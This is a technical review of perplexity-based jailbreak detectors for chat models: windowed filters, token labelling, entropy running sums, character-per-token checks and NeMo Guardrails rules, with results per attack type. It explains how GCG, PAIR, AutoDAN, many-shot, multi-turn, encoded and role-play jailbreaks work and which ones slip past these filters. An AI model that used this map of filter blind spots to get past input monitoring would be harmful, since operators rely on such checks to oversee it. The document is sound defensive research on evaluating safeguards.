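Alon and Kamfonas give "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" as an example of a request that chat models refuse. If "cake" replaces "bomb", the first eight words keep the same log-likelihoods, and only the last word can change the perplexity. If each word is one token, and "bomb" has a surprisal of 6 and "cake" a surprisal of 4, the mean surprisals differ by 2/9 and the harmful sentence's perplexity is about 25% higher. Leaving off a full stop made a bigger difference in Wang and colleagues' Wikipedia test. "Bomb" may also be the more expected word, in which case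 the harmful sentence has the lower perplexity.

The chat model should refuse a plain request like this one on its own. Natural-language jailbreaks are a bigger problem because they also get past the model's safety training. Many surround the request with more ordinary text. One prompt in *Breaking the Assumptions* tells a story about plane-crash survivors who trade information with a village, and asks the model to answer in character. Other attackers rewrite the request as an attempt at persuasion, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues note, or spread it over several messages that each seem harmless. Language models learn from many stories, arguments and polite questions, so they predict this kind of text well.

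If attacks and harmless prompts have the same distribution of scores, recall $r$ equals the false positive rate $f$ at every threshold. A filter strict enough to catch 30% of the attacks also flags 30% of the harmless prompts, and its AUROC is 0.5. Setting $r=f$ in the formula for precision gives $\pi$, the share of attacks among all prompts, so an operator who reviewed the flagged prompts would find attacks no more often than by picking prompts at random.

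Real distributions rarely match exactly. The table below assumes that both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and moves the average attack score relative to the average harmless one:

| Average attack score | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below harmless | 0.24 | 0.04% |
| same as harmless | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.5 above | 0.64 | 3% |
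| 1 above | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 above | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 above | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 above | 0.998 | 95% |

A modest difference between the averages therefore does little to help an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. If attacks are more predictable than harmless prompts, the filter does worse than flagging prompts at random.

If natural-language jailbreaks are more predictable than ordinary prompts, an operator could reverse the rule and flag unusually predictable prompts, but well-edited harmless prose is predictable too. NVIDIA's rule, which divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, works roughly this way. At the error rates NVIDIA reports, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.4% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

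### Why a smaller window does not help

Windows make a GCG suffix easier to detect because its tokens are much less probable than the surrounding text. The least likely window in a role-play prompt might contain a character's surname or an odd turn of phrase, as it might in a harmless short story.

Suppose each window in a jailbreak has the same probability $q$ of exceeding the threshold as a window in harmless text. Then recall on these jailbreaks equals the false positive rate on harmless prompts of the same length, because the previous section's formula, $1-(1-q)^K$ for $K$ windows, gives both. Changing the window size changes $q$ and $K$ in the same way for both groups.

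A windowed filter can look better than it is when jailbreaks are longer than harmless prompts. The prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions* average about 400 tokens, or 40 non-overlapping ten-token windows, based on a separate test in which removing the last tenth cut 39.6 tokens on average. If the chance of flagging each window, $q$, is one in 1,000, the filter would flag 3.9% of such jailbreaks but only 0.3% of harmless 30-token instructions. In a benchmark comparing these two groups, recall would be 13 times the false positive rate solely because the jailbreaks are longer.

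### Jailbreaks written by people

The 79 human-written jailbreaks in the 2023 experiment had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text. When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length, these prompts lay among harmless ones. Their classifier, which used both measurements, missed all 23 in the test set.

Half of all the attacks went into the training set, so the classifier should have had about 40 labelled natural-language jailbreaks to learn from, alongside about 122,000 harmless prompts. Marking the region around the jailbreaks as suspicious would have caught a few dozen attacks but also flagged many harmless prompts. The misses therefore show that harmless prompts were far more common wherever the jailbreaks fell, not that the two groups had identical distributions.

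The sample of 23 jailbreaks is small. A detector with a true recall of 12% would miss all 23 about one time in twenty, so the result rules out high recall but not occasional detection. The jailbreaks were also all written for one model, GPT-4.

These misses had little effect on the classifier's overall recall because human-written jailbreaks made up only 6% of the attacks in the test set. It caught 355 of the 382 attacks, or 93%. If half of the attacks had been human-written and the recall on each kind had stayed the same, it would have caught 49%. A single recall figure for "jailbreaks" therefore depends heavily on what share of them contain machine-made strings.

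### An audit with no detections

*Breaking the Assumptions* tested six defences, including a perplexity filter, on natural-language jailbreaks. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and from the researchers themselves. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

The 3,000 records come from 100 prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds. The five thresholds are not separate tests, because a prompt that doesn't trigger the most sensitive one can't trigger the others. If one reference model did all the scoring, as the audit's description implies, the target model didn't affect the scores either. In that case, the finding of zero detections is based on 100 observations, and the true detection rate on similar prompts could be as high as 3%. The 346 successes are also counted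 across all five thresholds, which is about 69 per threshold, and three quarters of the successes came from one model, Granite 4.1.

The thresholds are also unclear. The audit lists them as $k$ = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, with a sliding window of ten tokens, but doesn't define $k$. They can't be plain perplexities, because almost any text would exceed a perplexity of 2. They can't be mean surprisals either, since a mean surprisal of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of only 7.4. They might be multiples of some baseline, in which case the result depends on that baseline.

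A separate "token-ratio" rule filtered another 803 records, 27% of the total, even though none scored above the perplexity threshold. The audit doesn't define this rule and elsewhere calls the whole detector a token-ratio detector. The rule may have detected something useful, or it may flag a quarter of all long prompts. The audit can't show which, because it ran no harmless prompts through the filter to measure a false positive rate.

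With the filter in place, the jailbreak success rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 but rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. A detector that never fires can't cause either change. The token-ratio rule might explain the fall on Phi-4, but blocking prompts can't make more jailbreaks succeed, so the rise on Gemma 4 must have another cause, probably random variation in the model's replies.

The audit concludes that the attacks' perplexity fell within or below the range of harmless prompts, and that no threshold could catch them without rejecting most harmless traffic. It publishes no perplexity values to support this. Its definition of a semantic jailbreak also requires perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so the filter fails partly by definition. Testing a few GCG prompts would have shown whether the detector could flag anything at all. The zero detections are consistent with overlapping perplexity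 ranges but add little evidence for them.

### Recall by type of jailbreak

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) provide a better test because they fixed the false positive rate at 1% and reported each type of jailbreak separately. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the target and the scoring model. Their harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a large collection of dialogues, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. They kept only the harmless prompts that Llama answered and the jailbreaks that drew a helpful and harmful reply from it, as judged by a separate classifier.

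The first column of results below is for the perplexity filter, which scores the prompt. The second is for the same scoring method applied to the model's reply. The third is for a small neural network trained on Llama's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

| Jailbreak type | Recall, scoring the prompt | Recall, scoring the reply | Recall, activation detector |
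|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57.6% | 15.0% | 95.6% |
| Prefill | 7.7% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 6.3% | 20.0% | 66.3% |
| Multi-turn | 5.6% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Many-shot | 1.3% | 0.6% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 20.5% | 100% |
| PAIR | 0.0% | 1.5% | 83.3% |

Flagging prompts at random would give a recall of 1% in every row. Scoring the prompt did far better on GCG and slightly better on prefill, multi-turn and miscellaneous jailbreaks. On the other three types, it performed at or below chance. The activation detector caught most of the jailbreaks in every row at the same false positive rate, so the prompts could be told apart. However, it was trained on labelled examples, whereas the perplexity filter had only a threshold.

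In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply, so the prompt can be an ordinary sentence. A many-shot prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The exchanges follow one format, which makes later ones easier to predict. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise the prompt. Text from a language model tends to be more predictable than text that people type, which may explain why none of the PAIR prompts scored among the most suspicious 1%.

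Two different methods are called AutoDAN. The one in this table starts from "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts, which tell a model to act as a character without rules, and evolves them by recombining promising candidates. The AutoDAN-HGA attacks in the six-model comparison are related to this method, not to the AutoDAN that builds a suffix one token at a time.

Scoring the reply worked better than scoring the prompt on five of the seven jailbreak types. A model trained to refuse gives a low probability to at least the first few words of a compliant answer, so those words score as unlikely even when the attacker supplied them. But this filter can only run after the model has started to answer, and it caught less than 2% of PAIR and many-shot attacks.

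Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter on 850 prompts for each of six attacks, aimed at five models. They call their measure accuracy, but it must be close to recall, since a filter can score zero only by misclassifying everything in the set, and one that flags nothing gets harmless prompts right. The share detected was:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
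|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33% | 47% | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 23% |
| PAIR | 0% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Base64 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Zulu | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AutoDAN again refers to the method that evolves role-play prompts. DrAttack breaks a request into parts that look harmless separately. Most detection rates for AutoDAN, DrAttack and PAIR are at or near zero, as expected from the overlap argument. The exception is DrAttack against Llama-3-8B, where the filter caught 97%. GPT-2 scored the prompts for every target model, so the difference must come from the prompts themselves. Leng and colleagues don't explain it, and they write that the filter fails on DrAttack for every model, which contradicts their table. They also don't report the threshold, so their detection rates are hard to compare with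 those in other work.

The Base64 row reports the results of a test that Alon and Kamfonas suggested in 2023 but did not run. The filter caught nearly all the encoded requests because they are improbable text. The result is the same for all five models because the encoding doesn't depend on the target. An operator would still have to account for harmless encoded text that the filter could flag, such as an image or a security certificate that a programmer pastes into a chat.

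The Zulu row is more surprising, because GPT-2 was trained mainly on English and unfamiliar languages usually raise its perplexity. The tokenizer probably breaks Zulu words into many short pieces, and the pieces after the first may be fairly easy to guess. These would lower the average per token and keep it below the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues' bigram filter, however, rejected most requests in Finnish. A request in an unfamiliar language can therefore pass one perplexity filter and fail another, whether or not it is harmful.

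Some tests of "perplexity filters" don't measure perplexity. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, report that their filter made no difference to how often 20 role-play and obfuscated prompts succeeded on either of two models. The filter adds up points for special characters, signs of encoding, non-Latin letters and mixed languages, and never computes the probability of a token. The result therefore applies only to these rules, and it is weak evidence even about them, because Niloy and Rahaman judged success with a program that they acknowledge has defects.

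### Fluent suffixes

Fluent suffixes fall between GCG strings and natural-language jailbreaks. They are more probable than GCG strings but may be less probable than the requests they follow.

Another invented example shows why a small remaining difference in surprisal is hard to use. Suppose the tokens of ordinary text have a mean surprisal of 3 with a standard deviation of 3, and vary independently. The average over a ten-token window then has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens has ten non-overlapping windows, and the highest of them will typically average about 4.5 by chance, rising to about 5 in a 400-token prompt. A GCG suffix with a mean surprisal of 8 is well above both values, but a fluent suffix with a mean of 4.5 is hard to distinguish from the highest window of a harmless prompt.

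Whole-prompt perplexity performed at chance on the benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues because they matched the harmless prompts to fluent attacks in perplexity. They could do this only because two existing collections contained enough real harmless prompts at the same perplexities. However, one of these collections is multilingual, and the benchmark doesn't show how common such prompts are in any particular service. If an operator's users mostly write tidy English, fluent suffixes might still have higher perplexity than most of the users' prompts.

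Windows recovered part of the signal on that benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91 at the best window size for each model. This suggests that many of the suffixes still contained an unusually improbable stretch, although the GCG attacks in the mix would also have contributed. If the scores followed the normal curves in the earlier table, a filter with an AUROC in that range would catch between 10% and 33% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. On LLaMA-2-7B, the best windowed filter had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also plot one AdvPrompter attack in which no 15-token window reaches the threshold.

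### The cost to an attacker

Defenders of the filter can reply that it is useful even if some attacks pass, because it limits what an attacker can send. A suffix that must be probable as well as effective is harder to find, and the attacker may have to settle for a less effective one.

Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for suffixes that were both effective and probable. When the search gave probability a tenth of the weight, almost all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, harmful requests with these suffixes succeeded about as often as those without. Giving probability more weight made the suffixes even less effective.

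The comparison of three suffix lengths at the same weight makes the result less clear-cut. The three sets passed the windowed filter 17% to 32% of the time and had average success rates of 32% to 52%. The set with the 52% success rate may have kept some of its advantage after filtering. If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, between 5% and 17% of attempts would have done both. The true share is probably lower, because the suffixes with the most probable text are likely the least effective.

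The result also depends on the search methods available in 2023, and Jain and colleagues limit their conclusion to those methods. They allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations, the same number as in the original GCG attack. Later work only partly supports the result. Newer searches are more effective under a perplexity limit, although Boreiko and colleagues found that a strict limit still lowers their success rate considerably.

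The reply also applies only to attackers who use a search program. Someone who copies a role-play prompt from a public forum needs no computing power for a search and already has text that a perplexity filter will probably pass. How much the filter helps therefore depends on how well the chat model resists such prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, four of the six models refused all 100 natural-language jailbreaks without any defence. For a model like that, blocking GCG suffixes could stop an attack that might otherwise work. Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100, so an attacker would have little reason to use a suffix against it.

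Even the four resistant models were vulnerable when attackers spread a request over several messages. OLMo-3.1 and DeepSeek-r1 had refused all single-message attacks. But across 1,000 four-message conversations per model, with a monitor checking each turn, the jailbreak succeeded in 5% of conversations with OLMo-3.1 and 75.7% with DeepSeek-r1. The messages were polite and fluent, so a perplexity filter would probably have passed nearly all of them.

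## Detectors that replace the fixed window

No single window size suits every prompt, because an odd stretch of text can be any length. Some detectors use evidence from individual tokens without a fixed window size.

### Labelling every token

Hu and colleagues label each token in a prompt as normal or adversarial. Their method compares two probabilities for each token. The first is the probability that a language model, by default the smallest version of GPT-2, assigns to the token given the preceding text. The second is $1/N$, the probability of drawing the token at random from all $N$ printable tokens. This random draw is a crude model of what a search such as GCG produces.

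Let $c_i$ be 0 if token $i$ is normal and 1 if it is adversarial, and let $s_i$ be its surprisal. The method chooses the labels that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\,s_i+c_i\ln N\big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The penalty for labelling a token normal is its surprisal, and the penalty for labelling it adversarial is $\ln N+\mu$. Each change of label between neighbouring tokens adds a penalty of $\lambda$, which favours long runs of the same label. The defaults are $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$.

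Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. Then $\ln N$ is 10.8, and each adversarial label adds 9.8 to the total that the method minimizes. For a surname with a surprisal of 13 in the middle of an ordinary sentence, an adversarial label would lower the total by 3.2, but switching labels before and after the surname would add 40, so it stays normal. The method labels twenty tokens with a surprisal of 13 at the end of a prompt adversarial, because doing so lowers the total by 64 and requires only one switch, which adds 20. If one of those tokens were an ordinary word with a surprisal of 2, it would still be labelled adversarial, because a normal label would lower the total by only 7.8 and require two more switches, which would add 40.

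In this example, a run of seven such tokens is long enough at the end of a prompt, but a run in the middle needs 13. The operator must choose $\lambda$ instead of a window size, but $\lambda$ sets the total evidence a run needs rather than its minimum length. If $\lambda$ is zero, the method judges each token separately. If $\lambda$ is extremely large, all tokens get the same label, and the method works like a whole-prompt filter.

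A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible labellings, but the program doesn't need to try them all. At each token it stores the lowest cost of any labelling so far that ends in "normal" and the lowest cost of any that ends in "adversarial". A second pass, from the last token to the first, recovers the best labels. The running time grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Hu and colleagues found that the method often flagged the first token by mistake, because that token has no context. They therefore ignore its surprisal and let the next token's label determine its label.

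### Turning labels into probabilities

The probabilistic version also shows how close the decision was. It gives every possible labelling a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the labelling's total cost under the formula above. Adding up the probabilities of the relevant labellings gives the probability that a particular token is adversarial, or that no token in the prompt is. For a request about stealing from a charity, the probability of no adversarial tokens was 0.99997 without an adversarial suffix and about $10^{-27}$ with one.

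These probabilities may still help to rank prompts or highlight the suspicious part of one, but they are not realistic estimates of risk. With $\mu=-1$, the prior favours adversarial labels. For a 100-token prompt, it makes "every token is adversarial" $e^{100}$ times more probable than "every token is normal".

### Results for token labelling

Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests, and both classified every prompt correctly. With the default settings, 89% of the tokens that the first version labelled adversarial belonged to a suffix, and it found 98% of all suffix tokens. After a search over many values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, these figures became 99% and 96%. Larger models located the suffixes more precisely, with both figures above 99% for all four Llama 2 models. The paper describes no separate set of prompts for choosing the settings,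 so the tuned results may be optimistic.

Like the first test of the windowed filter, this test was easy because the plain requests were tidy English and the suffixes were unreadable. There were no false alarms among 107 prompts, but the true rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%. The test doesn't measure performance on code or other languages.

The cost formula also limits which suffixes the method can find. With the numbers used above, the method never labels a run of tokens in an otherwise ordinary prompt as adversarial if the run's mean surprisal is below 9.8 (a perplexity of about 18,000), however long the run is. Fluent suffixes would normally fall well below that threshold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes attacks have high perplexity and occur in unbroken sequences, and that it may need revision if attackers change how they generate suffixes.

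### Entropy and the system-prompt baseline

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their detector for fluent suffixes, whose tokens may each be fairly probable. It uses next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it reads the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is the average surprisal under the model's predicted distribution. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the surprisal is 0.11 if the first token appears and 2.30 if the second does, but the entropy is 0.33 in either case.

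Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy helps an attacker who wants fluent text, because it gives the attacker more plausible tokens to choose from. A suffix could then raise entropy over many tokens without containing any very improbable ones.

Entropy varies between models and between kinds of text, so the detector needs a baseline. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before the user's message. The baseline level $\hat\mu_0$ is the median entropy over the system prompt's tokens. The spread $\hat\sigma_0$ is 1.4826 times the median distance from that level, a factor that makes it equal the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Medians prevent a few unusual tokens from distorting the baseline. Each token in the user's message then gets a standardized value:

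$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

A value of 1 means that entropy is one unit of spread above the system prompt's median.

### A running sum with an alarm

The detector adds up the standardized values as it moves through the user's message, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k),\qquad W_0=0$$

The method subtracts the constant $k$, called the slack, at every token and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It is called CUSUM (cumulative sum) and dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection.

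Suppose six tokens have standardized entropies of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, with a slack of 0 and a threshold of 3:

| Token | Standardized entropy | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 (reset from −0.3) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The alarm goes off at token 6. The detector estimates that the suffix began at the token right after the last one where the sum was zero. Here that is token 3, although the clear rise begins at token 4. With a slack of 0.5, the sum would stay at zero through token 3 and reach only 1.5 by token 6, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If the alarm went off later and the sum hadn't returned to zero in between, the detector would put the start at token 4.

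In the example, four positive values in a row trigger the alarm, although none is large enough to do so alone. The detector can therefore find a long, mild change that a window might miss, and it has no boundaries that could split a suffix.

Real thresholds are much higher than 3. The conference poster by Alshaalan and Rodrigues uses 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B with a slack of 0. Starting from zero, a suffix that raised entropy by one unit would need 44 tokens to trigger an alarm, and a 20-token suffix would need to raise it by about 2.2 units. In the poster, the sum rises abruptly in GCG suffixes and gradually in fluent ones.

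A running sum can also raise false alarms on long harmless prompts. If a user's text had an average standardized entropy of 0.1, the sum would reach 43.9 after roughly 440 tokens. Even with an average of zero, chance variation raises the sum's maximum as the prompt gets longer. If the values were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum would average about 44 after 1,200 tokens. A positive slack reduces this problem but makes weak suffixes harder to detect.

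### Comparison with windows

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on the six models and perplexity-matched prompts they had used to compare window sizes. With a slack of 0, the results were:

| Model | F1, best window | F1, running sum | AUROC, best window | AUROC, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
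| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The running sum did clearly better than the fixed window on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-7B, its F1 was only 0.001 higher and its AUROC was lower. Its F1 varied a lot between fifths of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.11 on Vicuna-13B, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The fixed windows did not overlap, and using a stride of 1 might have narrowed the gap.

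The running sum handled high-perplexity harmless prompts better than the windows did. On harmless prompts matched to three times the attacks' perplexity, its average AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.88, while the windows got worse. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set new thresholds for each set of prompts, so this doesn't show that one threshold would keep working as an operator's traffic changed.

The running sum's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. Another test left one attack method out when setting the threshold and then measured F1 on that method. With a slack of 0, the running sum averaged between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many attack methods the test included, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best window. These scores are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The comparison slightly favours windows, since it uses the best window size for each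 test. Still, an operator can't assume that the running sum will do better against a new kind of suffix.

### Where the alarms go off

On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that 79.6% of the prompts flagged by the running sum had alarms only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% of those flagged by windows. The other 20.4% of the prompts flagged by the running sum were harmless.

Part of this difference comes from the counting method, which left out prompts where the window straddled the start of the suffix and so found only part of it. Including them raises the share for windows to between 55% and 66%. For one-token windows, the poster reports 62% where the paper reports 46%, without explaining the difference. The running sum also tends to raise its alarm late because it needs many tokens to reach the threshold, which helps keep alarms out of the short requests at the start.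 The percentages measure where alarms went off, not how close the estimated onset was to the suffix's true start.

The 79.6% and the F1 of 0.82 together imply that the running sum caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. These harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, but a filter with that error rate would refuse too many harmless prompts if it refused everything it flagged. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also propose using the detector to decide which prompts a slower safety classifier should check.

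### Is entropy necessary?

The detector differs from a windowed perplexity filter in two ways: it uses entropy instead of surprisal, and a running sum instead of a window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested these changes separately on LLaMA-2-7B, using one-token windows for comparison. The F1 scores were:

| | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One-token window | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Running sum | 0.87 | 0.82 |

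Replacing the window with a running sum raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Using entropy instead of surprisal lowered F1 with both methods. The improvement over windows therefore came from adding up evidence over many tokens, and plain surprisal would have made a better detector on this model.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues say they kept entropy because it allows a baseline from the system prompt and surprisal does not, but they don't explain why surprisal doesn't. The model also assigns a probability to each token of the system prompt, so an operator could compute a median surprisal in the same way.

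With surprisal as its input, the running sum is closely related to the token labelling of Hu and colleagues. Its highest value equals the largest total excess over the baseline in any unbroken run of tokens. Token labelling also detects unbroken runs with a large total excess, and $\lambda$ determines how large the excess must be. The two methods differ mainly in their baselines. Hu and colleagues use a baseline close to the surprisal of randomly chosen tokens. To detect fluent suffixes, a running sum needs a baseline much closer to the surprisal of ordinary text, so that many mildly improbable tokens can add up.

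Some of the running sum's success may come from prompt length, because a sum has more chances to grow in a longer prompt and the benchmark did not match prompts by length. The results for different slack values are consistent with this. A slack of −0.5 adds half a unit at every token, so the sum grows steadily even if entropy stays at the baseline. This setting improved F1 on all six models, with the largest gain on Vicuna-7B, from 0.77 to 0.85. A slack of 0.5 lowered F1 on both Vicuna models to about 0.7, below the best window's score. Testing a detector that only counted tokens would show how much length contributed.

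Neither token labelling nor the running sum needs training on labelled prompts, although the operator still has to choose settings. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a classifier that uses the model's logits, the raw scores from which next-token probabilities are calculated, to predict whether the reply will be harmful. In a supporting comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured an F1 of 0.82 for the running sum and 0.78 for the classifier, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. On attacks released with the classifier, they measured 0.98 and 0.90. They did not run the classifier on the six-model benchmark.

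### Surprisal minus entropy

Entropy can also correct surprisal for how predictable the next token was. After "My name is", many names are possible, so almost any name has high surprisal even though nothing is wrong with the sentence. The LessWrong post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* subtracts the entropy at each position from the token's surprisal and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $|V|$:

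$$S_2=\frac{s_t-H_t}{\ln|V|}$$

The post calls this score "surprise-surprise". It is zero when a token's surprisal equals the entropy of the model's prediction, and negative when the surprisal is lower. In an invented example for GPT-2, where $\ln|V|$ is about 10.8, a name with a surprisal of 8 and an entropy of 7 scores 0.09, while a suffix token with a surprisal of 12 and an entropy of 2 scores 0.92.

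The post used GPT-2 to compare requests with the GCG suffixes that followed them. Typical surprisal, also divided by $\ln|V|$, was about 0.4 in the requests and 0.9 in the suffixes. The new score was about −0.2 in the requests and 0.5 in the suffixes, a wider gap with little overlap. Typical entropy was about 0.6 in both, so entropy alone would hardly have separated them. But in LLaMA-2-7B, GCG suffixes made the running sum of entropy rise sharply, so a suffix's effect on entropy may depend on the model or on the particular attacks.

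The score might reduce false alarms from order numbers and other random strings. If the model detects that a string is random, its entropy and the surprisal will both be high, so the difference between them will be close to zero. The post does not test this, set a threshold or report a false positive rate, and it says that the score needs validation on other models and in other contexts. A filter would still need a way to combine the token scores into a decision about the whole prompt, such as a window or a running sum.

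### Characters per token

*Broken-Token*, from October 2025, describes a filter that needs only a tokenizer. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low. The filter targets encoded text, which tokenizers break into many short pieces. In one example, the GPT-4o tokenizer split a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifted each letter three places, the passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

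The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. The best threshold for each of the four tokenizers was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. Accuracy on each encoding was between 99.1% and 99.8%. The thresholds came from the same prompts used to measure accuracy, but overfitting should be negligible because each tokenizer has only one threshold and the dataset is large.

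For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings. This suggests that the filter caught nearly all of those encoded prompts, and that most errors came from wrongly flagging the same harmless prompts each time. If so, the false positive rate was between about 0.4% and 1.2%. That rate applies to English prompts, and code or long lists of numbers could produce more false positives.

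The filter doesn't require running a language model, and it can also help where perplexity works poorly. The individual tokens in some encoded text aren't very improbable. Binary text, for example, consists mostly of zeros and ones, so only a few tokens are likely at each position. With three small language models, *Broken-Token* found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from the originals, but perplexity and characters per token together did.

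The ratio doesn't work directly for Chinese or Arabic, where harmless text also has few characters per token. *Broken-Token* adds a check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding each token separately then produces more characters in total than the original prompt contains. For English and encoded English, the two counts are equal. The filter can use this difference to avoid mistaking ordinary Chinese for a cipher, but the study did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

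If only part of a prompt is encoded, the ordinary text around it raises the average token length. *Broken-Token* therefore returns to a sliding window, which is five tokens long in its example. The full method detected encoded text as short as about three tokens, so these windows can be shorter than most perplexity windows. The study illustrates the windowed version with an example but doesn't measure its error rates. It also doesn't test GCG suffixes, which would probably stand out less reliably because GCG can select long tokens as easily as short ones.

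### Natural-language jailbreaks

There is no good evidence that any of these four methods detects natural-language jailbreaks. In the LessWrong post, most human-written jailbreaks had a GPT-2 perplexity between 20 and 60, or a mean surprisal between 3.0 and 4.1. This is far below the level at which token labelling would flag them with the settings in the earlier example. The post did not report surprisal minus entropy for these prompts, but ordinary sentences should score near or below zero, as the plain requests did. Ordinary sentences also have a normal number of characters per token.

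The running sum doesn't require improbable words, so it could respond when a prompt moves from a story to a harmful request, if entropy rises at that point. Harmless prompts that change subject could also trigger it, and a role-play prompt written in one style throughout may contain no such rise.

The closest evidence comes from the benchmark's 200 AutoDAN-HGA attacks, because AutoDAN-HGA is related to a method that evolves role-play prompts. However, these attacks contain the mid-prompt change that the detector looks for, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues added AutoDAN-HGA's output as a suffix to a plain request. They limit their claims to optimized suffixes and recommend combining the detector with a classifier that judges a prompt's meaning.

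## Using the filter in a working system

A chat service can score a prompt before the chat model starts its reply or while the model is writing it. Scoring takes one pass over the prompt, while writing a reply takes about one pass per token, so a filter running alongside the model will usually finish first. If the filter flags the prompt, the service can discard the reply before the user sees it. If the model can send emails or change a calendar, the service must hold those actions until the filter finishes.

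### What to score and what it costs

In an ordinary chat, the filter only has to score the newest message. Earlier messages supply context, and the filter has already scored them. A service that reads emails, web pages or calendar entries has to score those too, because an attacker may have written them. Scoring each source separately shows the operator where the odd text came from. It also lets the operator set a different threshold for each source, which matters because harmless emails and chat messages may have different typical scores.

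The chat model itself can score prompts with almost no extra computation, but only if the serving software provides the scores. The software needs only the probabilities that follow the prompt's last token to start a reply, so it may skip the probabilities at earlier positions unless the operator requests them.

Operators who can't get these probabilities have to run a second model to score prompts. A model the size of GPT-2 should be much faster than LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier with seven or eight billion parameters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues timed two versions of LLaMA Guard at about half a second per prompt on an H100 graphics processor.

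### The rules in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library runs a second model, and the operator can put the checks on a separate server. The current documentation lists the two rules described earlier, with thresholds of 89.79 for length per perplexity and 1,845.65 for prefix and suffix perplexity. The operator switches both on together as an "input rail", a check on what the user sends. The code reference page *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.server* describes the text to score as the user's utterance, so an operator who also wants to check retrieved documents would probably have to submit them separately.

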